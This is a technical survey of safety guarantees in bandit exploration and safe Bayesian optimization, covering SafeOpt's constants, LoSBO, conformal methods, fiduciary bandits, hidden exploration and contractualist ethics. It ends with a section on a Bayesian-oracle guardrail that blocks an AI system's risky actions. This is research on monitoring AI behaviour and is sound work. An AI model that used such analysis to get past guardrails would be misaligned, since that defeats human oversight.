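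With noisy rewards, repeated trials of the first arm would gradually correct the mistake. Suppose the noise and the prior for the arm's mean both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the believed mean falls from 2 to 1.25 after one trial and to 0.65 after nine. If the designer had been surer, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the believed mean would take 100 trials to fall to 1.25.

High-probability safety can fail even sooner. Suppose a system must keep θx at or below 1, and the designer assumes that θ is at most 2. Before it has any data, the system may choose x = 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. If θ is actually 4, this first action makes θx equal 2, twice the limit. Setting δ to one in a million instead of 5% would make no difference, because the starting set of allowed actions doesn't depend on δ.

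Assuming the wrong noise level causes harm later. In the power-grid example, the estimate after 100 exploratory rounds would have to be about 4.5 standard errors too low before the allowed range became unsafe. If the noise is five times as large as assumed, the same gap is only 0.9 standard errors. The chance of an unsafe range in that round alone is then about 18%, even though δ is 5%.

### Approximate posteriors and dependent arms

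A system can verify Bayesian safety with certainty only if it can compute its posterior exactly. In large models it usually has to approximate the posterior, and it may then accept an arm that it would reject under the exact one.

One common method draws random samples from the posterior and averages them. The earlier arm, with a 97% chance of beating the default by 1 and a 3% chance of falling short of it by 100, should fail condition A. But 50 independent samples will miss the bad case about 22% of the time, and the system will then calculate an advantage of +1 and approve the arm.

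Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution in which the unknowns are independent. For a normal posterior, this gives the right averages but too little spread. If an arm's advantage has a correlation of 0.9 with one other unknown, the approximate standard deviation is only 44% of the correct one. If the arm's average advantage is one correct standard deviation above zero, the approximation gives it a 99% chance of beating the default instead of 84%. Condition A still gives the right answer, but condition B wrongly passes the arm at δ = 0.05.

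The arms may also depend on each other in ways the model leaves out. In the four-arm example, suppose arms 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both routes cross the same bridge, but the system treats them as independent. If arm 1 turns out to be worth 1, which is one standard deviation below its mean, arm 2's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.2. The system still uses 1, so its next lottery is half arm 2 and half arm 3. It certifies this lottery as having an expected reward of 0, but the correct figure is −0.4. The prior for each arm is right on its own, so checking the arms one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

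### Safety under a set of priors

In robust Bayesian analysis, the designer deals with doubt about the prior by using a set of reasonable priors. The system may make a choice only if that choice is Bayesian-safe under every prior in the set.

If the set consists of a range for each arm's mean, the system only has to check the lowest value in each range. Suppose the designer thinks the first arm in the lottery above has a mean between 0.5 and 2, and is sure that the other, unpromising arm has a mean of −1. The highest safe weight on the unpromising arm is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3, instead of the 2/3 that would be safe if the first arm's mean were known to be 2. If the first arm averages 0.5, agents get 0 on average, as promised. If it averages 2, they get 1, but the system tries the unpromising arm only half as often as it could have.

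The result now depends on how wide the set of priors is. In the 20-trial example, the uniform prior counts as much as two earlier trials, and the new option needs 10 successes to pass condition A. If the set contains priors of the same strength with means from 0.3 to 0.7, the option needs 11. If the priors can be worth up to 20 trials, it needs 14. If they can be worth any number of trials, some prior in the set will outweigh any record, so the system never leaves the default.

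A set of priors also doesn't control the error rate at a fixed truth. If the option's true success rate is 0.45, a rule that requires 11 successes still approves it in 25% of runs, compared with 41% under the uniform prior alone.

### SafeOpt with the customary constant

SafeOpt needs a bound B on the unknown function's norm, which measures how complex the function is. The norm depends on the kernel, the formula a Gaussian process uses to relate the function's values at different points. For example, a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the kernel treats the two points as unrelated. If the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.9, the norm is at least 4.5, because the function changes a lot between points that should have similar values.

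SafeOpt's confidence band extends β posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The tightest proved formula discussed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) sets β to B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, plus a term for noise, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a β above 10. In practice, people usually set β to 2, 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used this or a similar shortcut, which voids the guarantee.

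They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points, fitted the model with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function left the band anywhere. On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. That spread is close to the largest possible for this average, so the band must fail nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. According to the paper, the data come from inputs between 0 and 1 but the check runs from −2 to 2, so some of the failures may be in places where the model had no data.

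A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 included at least one unsafe trial. None did with the proved formula, the true norm and δ = 0.01. With the same formula but a norm bound of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 did.

That function was the worst of the 100. The table shows the results for all 100 and includes results for LoSBO, an alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Final performance is how far the chosen setting is above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

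| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

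The second row shows why condition C includes "for every θ". With B = 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs is below the promised 1%, but the share on the worst function is more than 13 times δ. Someone who looked only at the average would wrongly think the guarantee had held.

The table also shows why people use the shortcut. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never start exploring, and doubling the bound to be careful raises this to 68%. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such shortcuts often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues accept this where a crash only means a failed experiment, but they object that nobody can find a good β by trial and error where a crash destroys the robot or injures a patient, because the trials would have to be safe too.

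### A bound on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues went through the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. LoSBO therefore drops the norm from the safety check. It keeps SafeOpt's limit L on how fast the function can change, known as a Lipschitz bound, and adds a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it admits a new point x′ if

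y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower confidence bound. If h is 3, L is 1, E is 0.1 and the measurement y is 4.2, every point within 1.1 of the measured point is safe.

This guarantee has no δ. If L and E are correct, no trial is ever unsafe. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe point to try next, so a wrong kernel or a small β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

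But if L is really 2 in this example, the function could fall to 1.9 at the edge of the supposedly safe region. A fixed E also excludes normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set L by measuring the true function's steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. The zeros in the last row therefore confirm the proof but don't show that an engineer could have found L in advance. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores properly, although it did so in the tests.

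*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) presents the same results to control engineers, without new experiments. It suggests getting L from physics or a detailed simulation, and says that users have to judge the assumptions case by case. An engineer can give a reason for a limit on slope, such as how quickly a motor responds, but would find it much harder to say why a norm should be below 10 rather than 20.

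### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm but try to estimate it. Data can show that a norm is large but not that it is small, because the function could have a narrow dip between any two points the system has tried, and such a dip can make the norm arbitrarily large. An upper bound on the norm therefore always needs a further assumption.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, generate many random functions that fit the data and calculate their norms. Their bound on the true function's norm is the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In three small examples with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. They assume that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. They say this can fail if the true norm is very large, the data are few and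 the random functions vary too little. They prove that the norm estimate is reliable under this assumption, but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies that proof under a different assumption. The method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards the largest (just under 80) and uses the largest that remains as the bound. It can also estimate separate norms for small regions around the points already tried, which helps because the function often changes most sharply where it is unsafe. For example, a controller that multiplies an error by 0.9999 at each step slowly removes it, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 makes it grow without limit.

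With the paper's settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that every trial is safe, and the theorem holds with 99% confidence. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm was too low for two. But these functions were sums of the same kind as the random ones used for the estimate, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of function. The method also tuned a real balancing pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

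The theorem assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms come from the same probability distribution. This is in effect a prior, and the paper admits in its discussion of limitations that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". The 89% is then an average over functions drawn from the designer's distribution, whereas condition C requires a guarantee for every function. The paper rightly responds that an assumed norm bound also restricts which functions are possible, but SafeOpt's guarantee holds for every function within the bound.

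Work on estimating the norm continues, for instance in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for different kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known. The kernel can also be wrong. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the kernel is too limited, the guarantee applies only to the best approximation of the real system. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

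### Counting violations with conformal prediction

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids assumptions about the function by allowing some safety violations. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that correct a model's uncertainty estimates using its past errors. The designer sets an acceptable share of unsafe trials, α, and the system adjusts its caution according to how many have occurred.

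The algorithm works like SafeOpt but sets β from a running score. With 100 trials, an α of 10%, a starting score of 0 and the paper's update rate set to 2, each unsafe trial raises the score by 1.83 and each safe one lowers it by 0.17. A score of 0.95 gives the usual 95% band of about two standard deviations. At 1 or above, the band is infinitely wide, and the system may use only the seed options.

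When the score is 1 or more, every trial is safe, so the score can only fall. It therefore never goes above 2.83. More than 10 unsafe trials would push it above that, so the run can have at most 10. The proof doesn't depend on the kernel, the norm or the slope, so this limit holds however bad the model is.

The guarantee is also much weaker than SafeOpt's. A system could meet the same target by exploring recklessly until 10 trials had been unsafe and then using only the seed options. The algorithm spreads its violations out more sensibly than that, but it reduces its safety margin after safe trials. With the settings above, 11 safe trials after the first violation bring the score back to 0, where the system applies no safety margin. The limit also counts all violations equally, whatever their size.

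Zhang and colleagues tested the conformal method with a kernel that treated the function's values as related over three times the correct distance. With a target violation rate of 30% over 50 trials, the method stayed below the target throughout. SafeOpt, which is designed for no violations, exceeded 30% for much of the run. The conformal method also reached 97.5% of the best possible value after 20 rounds, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% after 25. When SafeOpt had the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, it had no violations.

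The method needs feedback after each trial on whether that trial was safe. In one of the paper's applications, which recommends films, a recommendation is unsafe if the user rates it below 4 out of 5, so the rating shows at once whether it was safe. If the feedback is noisy, the system also needs a limit on how likely large errors are, and it counts a trial as unsafe unless the measurement clears the threshold by some margin. With 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and normal noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. Such a margin wouldn't work for the treatment in the 20-trial example. One success is such weak evidence of a true success rate above one half that the system would have to count every trial of the new option as unsafe.

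Comparing a new option with a default is harder still, because nobody sees what the default would have done for the same person. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) studies this problem for a new drug and an existing standard of care. The method trains a predictor on some records of earlier patients on standard care and uses the rest to measure how far outcomes exceed the predictions. With 99 patients in the second group, the margin is the 95th smallest excess. For a new patient, there is at least a 95% probability that the prediction plus this margin is at least as high as the outcome would have been under standard care. The new drug's result must then come within a set tolerance of that figure.

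This requires the new patient to be comparable to the earlier ones. If the records come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the method can give more weight to the older patients in the records. It can't correct for a difference in something nobody recorded, such as how ill the patients were when they arrived.

### How each failure would come to light

Results that fall short of forecasts reveal an overly optimistic prior. In the first failure above, the forecast for the promising arm is 2 and the true average is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the average of four draws will be about three standard errors below the forecast. The lottery draws this arm a third of the time, so four draws take about 12 runs. An overly pessimistic prior may never be detected, because the system may never try the arm.

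In the second failure, the system certifies that θx is at most 1, but the first action produces 2. If the system measures θx with noise of standard deviation 0.1, one measurement is enough to show that the assumed bound is wrong. If θ were 2.2 instead of 4, θx would exceed 1 by only 0.1, and the system would need about nine measurements, each from an unsafe action, for that excess to reach three standard errors.

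| False assumption | What could reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean too high | rewards below forecast over several runs | too few runs, or a very confident prior |
| Prior mean too low | a trial that a better arm makes affordable | the system never tries the arm |
| Poor approximation of the posterior | tests on simulated data | a bad case too rare to appear in the tests |
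| Arms wrongly treated as independent | comparing pairs of arms over many runs | each arm fits its own prior |
| Bound on θ too low | a measurement above the certified maximum | noise, or a limit that the system can't measure |
| Norm bound too low | a fitted curve whose norm is above the bound | a sharp drop between the points tried |
| Slope bound too low | two measurements that differ by more than L · d + 2E | a steep section that the system hasn't reached |
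| Noise bound too low in the conformal method | repeated measurements of the same option | unsafe trials that the system counts as safe |

The designer can check an approximate posterior before serving anyone, using the simulation test from Stan's documentation. The test relies on the prior, so it can find a mistake in the computation but not in the prior. The checks on the norm and the slope can show that a bound is too low but not that it is right. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann observe that the fitted curve's norm approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so the true norm may exceed the bound even when the fitted norm doesn't.

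## What does each guarantee give the person served?

A system can meet its guarantee, with every assumption true, and still leave an agent worse off than the default would have. How much the guarantee protects that agent depends on whether we judge the choice before the system draws an arm, after the draw, after the agent gets the reward, or with full knowledge of θ.

### One lottery, judged at four points

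The opening lottery in the four-arm example of Bahar and colleagues, with 1/3 on arm 1 and 2/3 on arm 3, is Bayesian-safe because its expected reward is 0, the same as the default's. But with normal priors around 2 and −1, arm 1 is worth less than 0 with probability 2.3%, and arm 3 with probability 84.1%. The chance that the agent does worse than the default is therefore

1/3 × 0.023 + 2/3 × 0.841 ≈ 0.57

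An agent who does worse loses 1.28 on average, and an agent who does better gains 1.68. Losses are more frequent, but the larger gains make up for them, which is all that Bayesian safety requires.

| Point of judgement | What the agent has | Guarantee that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | an expected reward of 0 and a 57% chance of doing worse than the default | Bayesian safety |
| After the draw | arm 1, with an expected reward of 2 and a 2% chance of doing worse, or arm 3, with an expected reward of −1 and an 84% chance | ex-post individual rationality, which excludes arm 3 |
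| After the reward | an actual gain or loss | a limit on realised outcomes, such as Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit on toxicity |
| With θ known | the true value of the arm | high-probability safety |

The last two rows are equivalent in this model because an arm's reward is fixed, so seeing it reveals the truth. They differ when rewards are noisy, because an arm that is truly better can still give a particular agent a low reward.

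A system that must satisfy condition C could not offer this lottery. The arms are independent, so learning about one arm cannot rule out a negative value for another. The agent would get the default and a reward of exactly 0.

### How strict is Bayesian safety?

Ex-post individual rationality, from Bahar and colleagues' *Fiduciary Bandits*, is stricter than the condition they call safety in its "(arguably) most stringent form". It applies after the draw instead of before it. They say that their safety condition may be the strictest constraint that still allows learning, but a system that obeys ex-post individual rationality can also learn. In the four-arm example, such a system could give arm 1 to the first agent and arm 2 to the second. The first agent would then have an expected reward of 2 and only a 2.3% chance of doing worse than the default.

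The stricter rule would never allow arms 3 and 4, whose means are negative, but with these priors that hardly matters. Once the system has tried arms 1 and 2, later agents can expect about 2.201 each. Trying the other two arms would raise this by only about 0.003. The opening lottery lowers the first agent's expected reward by 2, so it would take roughly 700 later agents to make up that loss. The reason to explore is much stronger in examples with long shots, like those in *Fiduciary Bandits*.

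Bayesian safety also doesn't limit how likely an agent is to do worse, because a small chance of a large gain can offset an almost certain loss.

The condition is also strict in that it applies in every round, uses all the system's information, and does not let one agent's gain offset another's expected loss. In the fixed-reward model, the algorithm limits how many agents can do worse than the default. Only an agent who draws an untried arm can do so, because the system gives all the others either the default or an arm already known to be better. With four arms, at most four agents per run can do worse, even if the system serves a million. There is no such limit when rewards are noisy, because a single trial is no longer enough to tell whether an arm is bad.

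### Agents who dislike risk

Bahar and colleagues propose making the condition more protective by replacing the reward X with f(X). If f counts losses double, arm 1 scores 1.99 and arm 3 scores −2.08, so the highest safe weight on arm 3 falls from 67% to 49%. The agent's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.53, and the chance of doing worse falls from 57% to 42%.

Suppose instead that f is 1 for any result at least as good as the default and −19 for any worse result. The average of f is then at least 0 only if the chance of a worse result is at most 5%. This condition is posterior-probability safety applied to a lottery. It cuts the weight on arm 3 to 3.3%, and arm 2 no longer passes alone, because it has a 16% chance of being worth less than 0.

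Under this second f, the default scores 1, so the system can mix it directly with arm 3, at 94% and 6%, and repeat this for one agent after another until one of them draws arm 3. Each agent has at most a 5% chance of doing worse, but gets nothing in return for the risk, and the expected reward is slightly negative. The designer could prevent this by imposing both conditions at once. A single f will still be wrong for some agents, because they differ in how much risk they accept.

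### Whose knowledge counts?

An agent who can refuse a recommendation will judge it by what she knows, which is usually less than the system knows. A system is incentive compatible if an agent who hears "take arm a" expects arm a to be at least as good as any other, given the priors and the recommendation. Individual rationality uses the system's information instead. Bahar and colleagues therefore call the two conditions orthogonal, and a system can satisfy either without the other.

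The opening lottery is individually rational but not incentive compatible if the first agent knows she is first. She sees only the arm the system drew. If it is arm 3, she knows its expected reward is still −1 because nobody has tried any arm yet, so she refuses it and takes arm 1.

She could also object to comparing the lottery with a default worth 0. If she knows the priors, she would choose arm 1 on her own and expect 2, so a lottery worth 0 is worse for her. *Fiduciary Bandits* avoids this problem by making the default the arm with the highest prior mean. The 2025 paper returns to that assumption when it studies agents who can refuse. Even then, an agent may have private knowledge, such as a road closure the app hasn't recorded, that gives her a better alternative than the system's default.

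### Hidden exploration

A system can also be incentive compatible without being individually rational, by using information the agent lacks. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) explains the technique, which researchers call hidden exploration. The system mixes a few exploratory recommendations with many made for the agent's own benefit, and the agent can't tell which kind she has received.

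A default route is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a new route is worth 20 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise, so their means are 5 and 4. Agent 1 takes the default, and only the system sees the result. If the default is worth 0, the system recommends the new route to agent 2, which is good advice. If the default is worth 10, the system still recommends the new route with probability just under 2/3.

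When agent 2 hears "take the new route", she has to allow for both possibilities. The default is worth 0 with probability 1/2, and the system then always recommends the new route. The default is worth 10 and the system recommends the new route anyway with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Given the recommendation, the chance that the default is worth 10 is therefore

(1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 2/5

so she expects 4 from the default and 4 from the new route. Because the system uses slightly less than 2/3, the new route looks slightly better, and she follows the advice. The system can get her to try the new route up to 5/6 of the time, which is the maximum according to a formula that Slivkins proves. If it told her everything it knew, she would try the new route only half the time.

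The difference leaves Agent 2 worse off. If the system revealed everything, she would average 7, getting 10 half the time and an expected 4 otherwise. Under hidden exploration, she averages 5, the same as she would get without the system, because all the benefit of the system's information goes into exploration.

For longer runs, Slivkins gives a general recipe. The system explores with a fixed small probability ε in each round and otherwise recommends whatever looks best. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, agents will comply if

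ε < (1/3) · E[ G · 1{G > 0} ]

where G is the amount by which the new arm looks better than the default, given what the system has learned from its first trials of the default. The indicator 1{G > 0} keeps only the cases where it does look better. In the route example, G is 0.2 half the time and negative otherwise, so ε can be up to 1/30. This is a cautious bound, since a probability of nearly 2/3 worked for agent 2. If the default could never look worse than the new arm, however, no agent would ever agree to explore.

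#### A betrayal of trust?

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues say that agents would naturally see such recommendations as "a betrayal of trust". When the default is worth 10, the system has recorded this and still sends agent 2 to a route with an expected value of 4. She would refuse if she could see the records. Their 2020 paper adds that hidden exploration is a poor choice for a company that can be held liable for its recommendations or wants people to keep using its service.

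The argument for hidden exploration is that it benefits later agents. When the default is worth 10, a Bayesian-safe system can never try the new route, so everyone gets 10. If one agent tries it, later agents get 20 in a fifth of cases and 10 in the rest, an average of 12. On average, agent 2 loses 6 and 1,000 later agents gain a total of 2,000. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) raises the possibility of a similar benefit in medical trials, where patients' reluctance to take part is a major obstacle.

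Slivkins's model also gives a partial answer to the charge of betrayal. The system hides its data from the agents, but they know its policy, including how often it explores, and still choose to follow its advice. This defence is convincing only if users know the policy, and few people could say how often their navigation app experiments on them. Slivkins acknowledges that the model assumes agents who maximise their expected reward. It leaves out people who dislike risk, who resent being singled out to explore, or who won't follow advice without seeing the evidence.

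Hidden exploration protects agents only on average over the prior. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), notes that the basic algorithm has no guarantee for a particular true state of the world.

A system can satisfy both conditions if it learns more slowly. Bahar and colleagues divide the agents into groups of size B and choose one agent at random from each group for a Bayesian-safe exploratory lottery. The others get the default or, once the system has found something better, the arm that looks best. The required size is

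B = ⌈H / (ξγ)⌉ + 1

where H is the highest possible reward. The other two numbers mean that, for every arm, there is a chance of more than γ that its prior mean exceeds the actual rewards of all the other arms by more than ξ. With H = 10, ξ = 1 and γ = 0.05, each group has 201 agents, so exploration takes about 200 times as long.

### When agents have different priors

Bayesian safety uses the system's prior, which an agent may not share. An agent who thinks that arm 1 has a mean of 1 instead of 2 values the opening lottery at 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the safety guarantee does not hold under that agent's beliefs. A system could use only lotteries that are safe under every agent's prior, but it would first have to learn those priors.

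*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) shows that a system can give agents a reason to follow its advice without knowing their priors, even if those priors conflict. The method relies on agents not knowing exactly how many others came before them. This uncertainty already helps in the simpler model, where Bahar and colleagues prove that their ordinary algorithm is incentive compatible if there are enough agents and each thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that arm 3 is the best, and the system serves 10,000 agents. On average, close to 100 agents per run hear "take arm 3" because it is the best arm, and at most one hears it because nobody has tried it.

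Ramalingam and colleagues build on swap regret. For each arm, consider the agents who were recommended it and the most they could have gained in total if they had all switched to the same alternative. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all the arms. If the average per round is close to zero, an agent who could be in any of the rounds has little reason to disobey her recommendation, whatever she believes about the arms.

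Agents can know roughly what their place is, because some algorithms keep regret low over every long enough stretch of rounds at once. Their uncertainty must span more than about √T of the T rounds. In the paper's example, a customer knows she is the 113,495th, give or take 500.

Each agent must also think that every arm has some chance α of being the best by at least a margin Δ, and that rewards change only slowly. If rewards are constant and the agent is very unsure of her place, the most she can expect to gain by disobeying is of the order of

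r / (α(Δ − r))

where r is the average swap regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, r = 0.01, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, this is about 0.53, which is too large to be of much use. If r falls to 0.001, it is about 0.05. The result is much larger than r because bad advice about a rarely recommended arm has little effect on the average over all rounds.

This guarantee needs no prior from the designer, but it holds only on average over the places an agent might occupy. An agent who arrives in an exploratory round can still get an arm that the system expects to be bad. Unlike Bayesian safety, the guarantee also doesn't compare the recommendation with the default given what the system knows.

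### Harm to many agents at once

Under high-probability safety, the chance that any action in the entire run is unsafe is at most δ, whatever θ is. Before the run starts, the chance that a given agent's action will be unsafe is therefore also at most δ. But all the agents rely on the same data and usually on the same sequence of confidence sets. If one of these sets does not contain the true θ, the system may choose unsafe actions for many agents in a row.

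Suppose two systems each serve 1,000 agents, and each agent's risk of an unsafe action is at most 5% in both. The first exposes each agent to an independent 5% chance, so a typical run affects about 50 agents, and a run that affects none is practically impossible. The second satisfies condition C with δ = 0.05, so at least 95% of runs affect nobody, but the others could affect all 1,000. The difference would be large for a hospital that has to treat the injured or an insurer that has to compensate them.

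Condition C does not limit the number or size of unsafe actions in a failed run. Later data may correct the mistake. For example, a grid operator who underestimates θ chooses larger settings, and the measurements at those settings reveal more about θ. But if a system tests a treatment once, reaches the wrong conclusion and stops learning, it will give the same wrong treatment to everyone who follows.

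In the fixed-reward model, a bad prior does limited damage within one run, because trying an arm replaces its prior with its actual value. But a designer may also use the same prior in many places, and the error then adds up across them, while good and bad luck largely cancel. Suppose an app starts up in 1,000 cities with the opening lottery, and arm 3 really averages −2 instead of −1. The loss of 2/3 per first agent, calculated earlier, then comes to about 667 in total. With a correct prior, the first agents' total would be around 0, with a standard deviation of only 55.

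High-probability safety has the same weakness if its assumptions are wrong in every city. If the assumptions are right and δ is 5%, noise should cause failures in no more than about 50 of the 1,000 cities. But if the designer set the bound on θ too low, all 1,000 could fail on the first day.

### Does a fair prospect justify a bad outcome?

With the correct prior, about 570 of the 1,000 first agents would still do worse than the default. Moral philosophers have long disputed questions like whether the lottery wronged them. Contractualists judge an act by whether it can be justified to each person it affects, not by whether its total benefit is large enough. T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists disagree about whether to assess a person's complaint by the risk she faced or the harm she suffered.

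Johann Frick defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if the second vaccine is used, but it gives every child the better prospect, so Frick thinks using it is justifiable to each of them.

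Scanlon's 1998 book took the other side, arguing that a low probability of harm affects how much care we must take but does not weaken the complaint of the person harmed. Sophia Reibetanz argued in the same year that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, we should count it in full even if we don't know who. On this view, the 570 agents have complaints based on what they lost, and the designer has to weigh those against what other agents would lose without exploration.

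The opening lottery is harder to defend than Frick's vaccine, even on his view. Each child who gets the vaccine takes a risk for a better prospect. The first agent in the four-arm example takes more risk than under the default for a prospect worth exactly as much on average, and the benefit of exploring goes to others. She has no reason to welcome the lottery, though she also has no complaint if only averages matter.

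Frick also requires each later act in a plan with several stages to be justifiable to the people it affects, given what is known at the time. Without this condition, his view might permit forced medical experiments on people chosen by lottery, provided that the lottery gave everyone a better prospect beforehand. The condition also counts against a portfolio. Once the system has drawn arm 3, it gives the agent an option expected to be worse than the default, for the benefit of others. Ex-post individual rationality avoids this objection because the system never draws such an arm. A designer could reply that the draw and the recommendation are one automatic step, so nobody makes a second decision, but this reply is weak because the designer chose to build the system that way.

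Agents can change the moral position by agreeing to the lottery beforehand. Bayesian safety doesn't require the system to ask them.

### The comparison with trustees

The words "fiduciary" and "portfolio" suggest a comparison with trust law, which has long dealt with people who take risks on behalf of others. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), under which a court judges each of a trustee's investments as part of the whole portfolio and each decision by the circumstances at the time. A risky share can therefore be a proper investment if the rest of the portfolio balances it, even if the share later becomes worthless.

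Bayesian safety has both features. It allows an arm with a negative mean if another arm in the portfolio offsets it, and it ignores how the draw turns out. But a trust's beneficiary has an interest in the whole portfolio, while an agent gets a single arm. A beneficiary with 1/3 of her money in arm 1 and 2/3 in arm 3 would receive the weighted average of the two rewards, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The agent's lottery has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.73.

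Diversification widens the difference. If the beneficiary spread her money equally over 100 independent pairs like this one, the standard deviation would fall to 0.075. If the system drew one arm from the same 200, the agent's standard deviation would still be 1.73. Khezeli and Bitar's mixtures are closer to the trustee's case, because each patient receives a small amount of the new drug along with the standard one. Many choices can't be mixed this way. For example, a driver can't take a third of one road and two thirds of another.

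The law also requires more of a trustee than a good average. The Act requires a level of risk that suits the trust, and reasonable care in checking the relevant facts. A trustee who forms beliefs carelessly can't defend an investment by showing that it looked good under those beliefs, whereas Bayesian safety allows any prior. A trustee must also invest solely in the interest of the beneficiaries. If there are several, the trustee must treat them impartially and may balance the interests of present and future beneficiaries. A designer could claim the same discretion by treating all the agents as beneficiaries of one trust, but would then give up the separate guarantee for each agent.

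## Can beliefs be used to bound the true risk of harm?

Bayesian safety relies on the system's prior, while high-probability safety usually relies on confidence sets. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) combines the two approaches. It builds a set of plausible theories from the posterior and proves that, with high probability, this set gives an upper limit on the true risk of harm.

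The purpose is to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. Nobody can test a system in every possible situation, so the guardrail estimates the risk of each action just before the system would take it. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, such as a patient's death.

Bengio and colleagues call each possible value of θ a theory. A theory assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action in every situation.

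### Why the average can understate the risk

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts. Suppose ten experts have theories that fit the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Nine put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. If the tenth expert is right, the true risk is 50%, about ten times the average.

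If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is calibrated over many such committees, but that doesn't help the people affected when the tenth expert is right.

A guardrail that used the highest estimate, 50%, would never understate the risk. But a large enough set of theories will include one that predicts harm from every action. The guardrail can instead use the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible given the data. The proof limits how implausible the true theory can come to look, and the designer can use that limit to decide how many theories to keep.

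### The proof

Let qₜ be the posterior probability of the true theory after t observations, and q₀ its prior probability. The system can't observe qₜ, because the true theory is unknown. The proof only needs a lower bound on qₜ.

By Bayes' rule, a new observation z changes qₜ to

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ · P*(z) / P̄(z)

where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and P̄(z) is the average of its probabilities under all the theories, weighted by the posterior. Both take the earlier observations into account. Inverting the equation gives

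1/qₜ₊₁ = (1/qₜ) · P̄(z) / P*(z)

Each observation z actually occurs with probability P*(z), so the average of 1/qₜ₊₁ is the right side multiplied by P*(z) and summed over all possible z. P*(z) cancels, which leaves 1/qₜ times a sum of P̄(z) that is at most 1. Therefore 1/qₜ never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the system gives equal probability to this theory and to a rival theory that it does so 40% of the time. The true theory starts with probability q₀ = 0.5, so 1/q₀ is 2. Heads raises the true theory's probability to 0.6, so 1/q becomes 1.67. Tails lowers it to 0.4, so 1/q becomes 2.5. The average of 1/q after the flip is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, the same as before.

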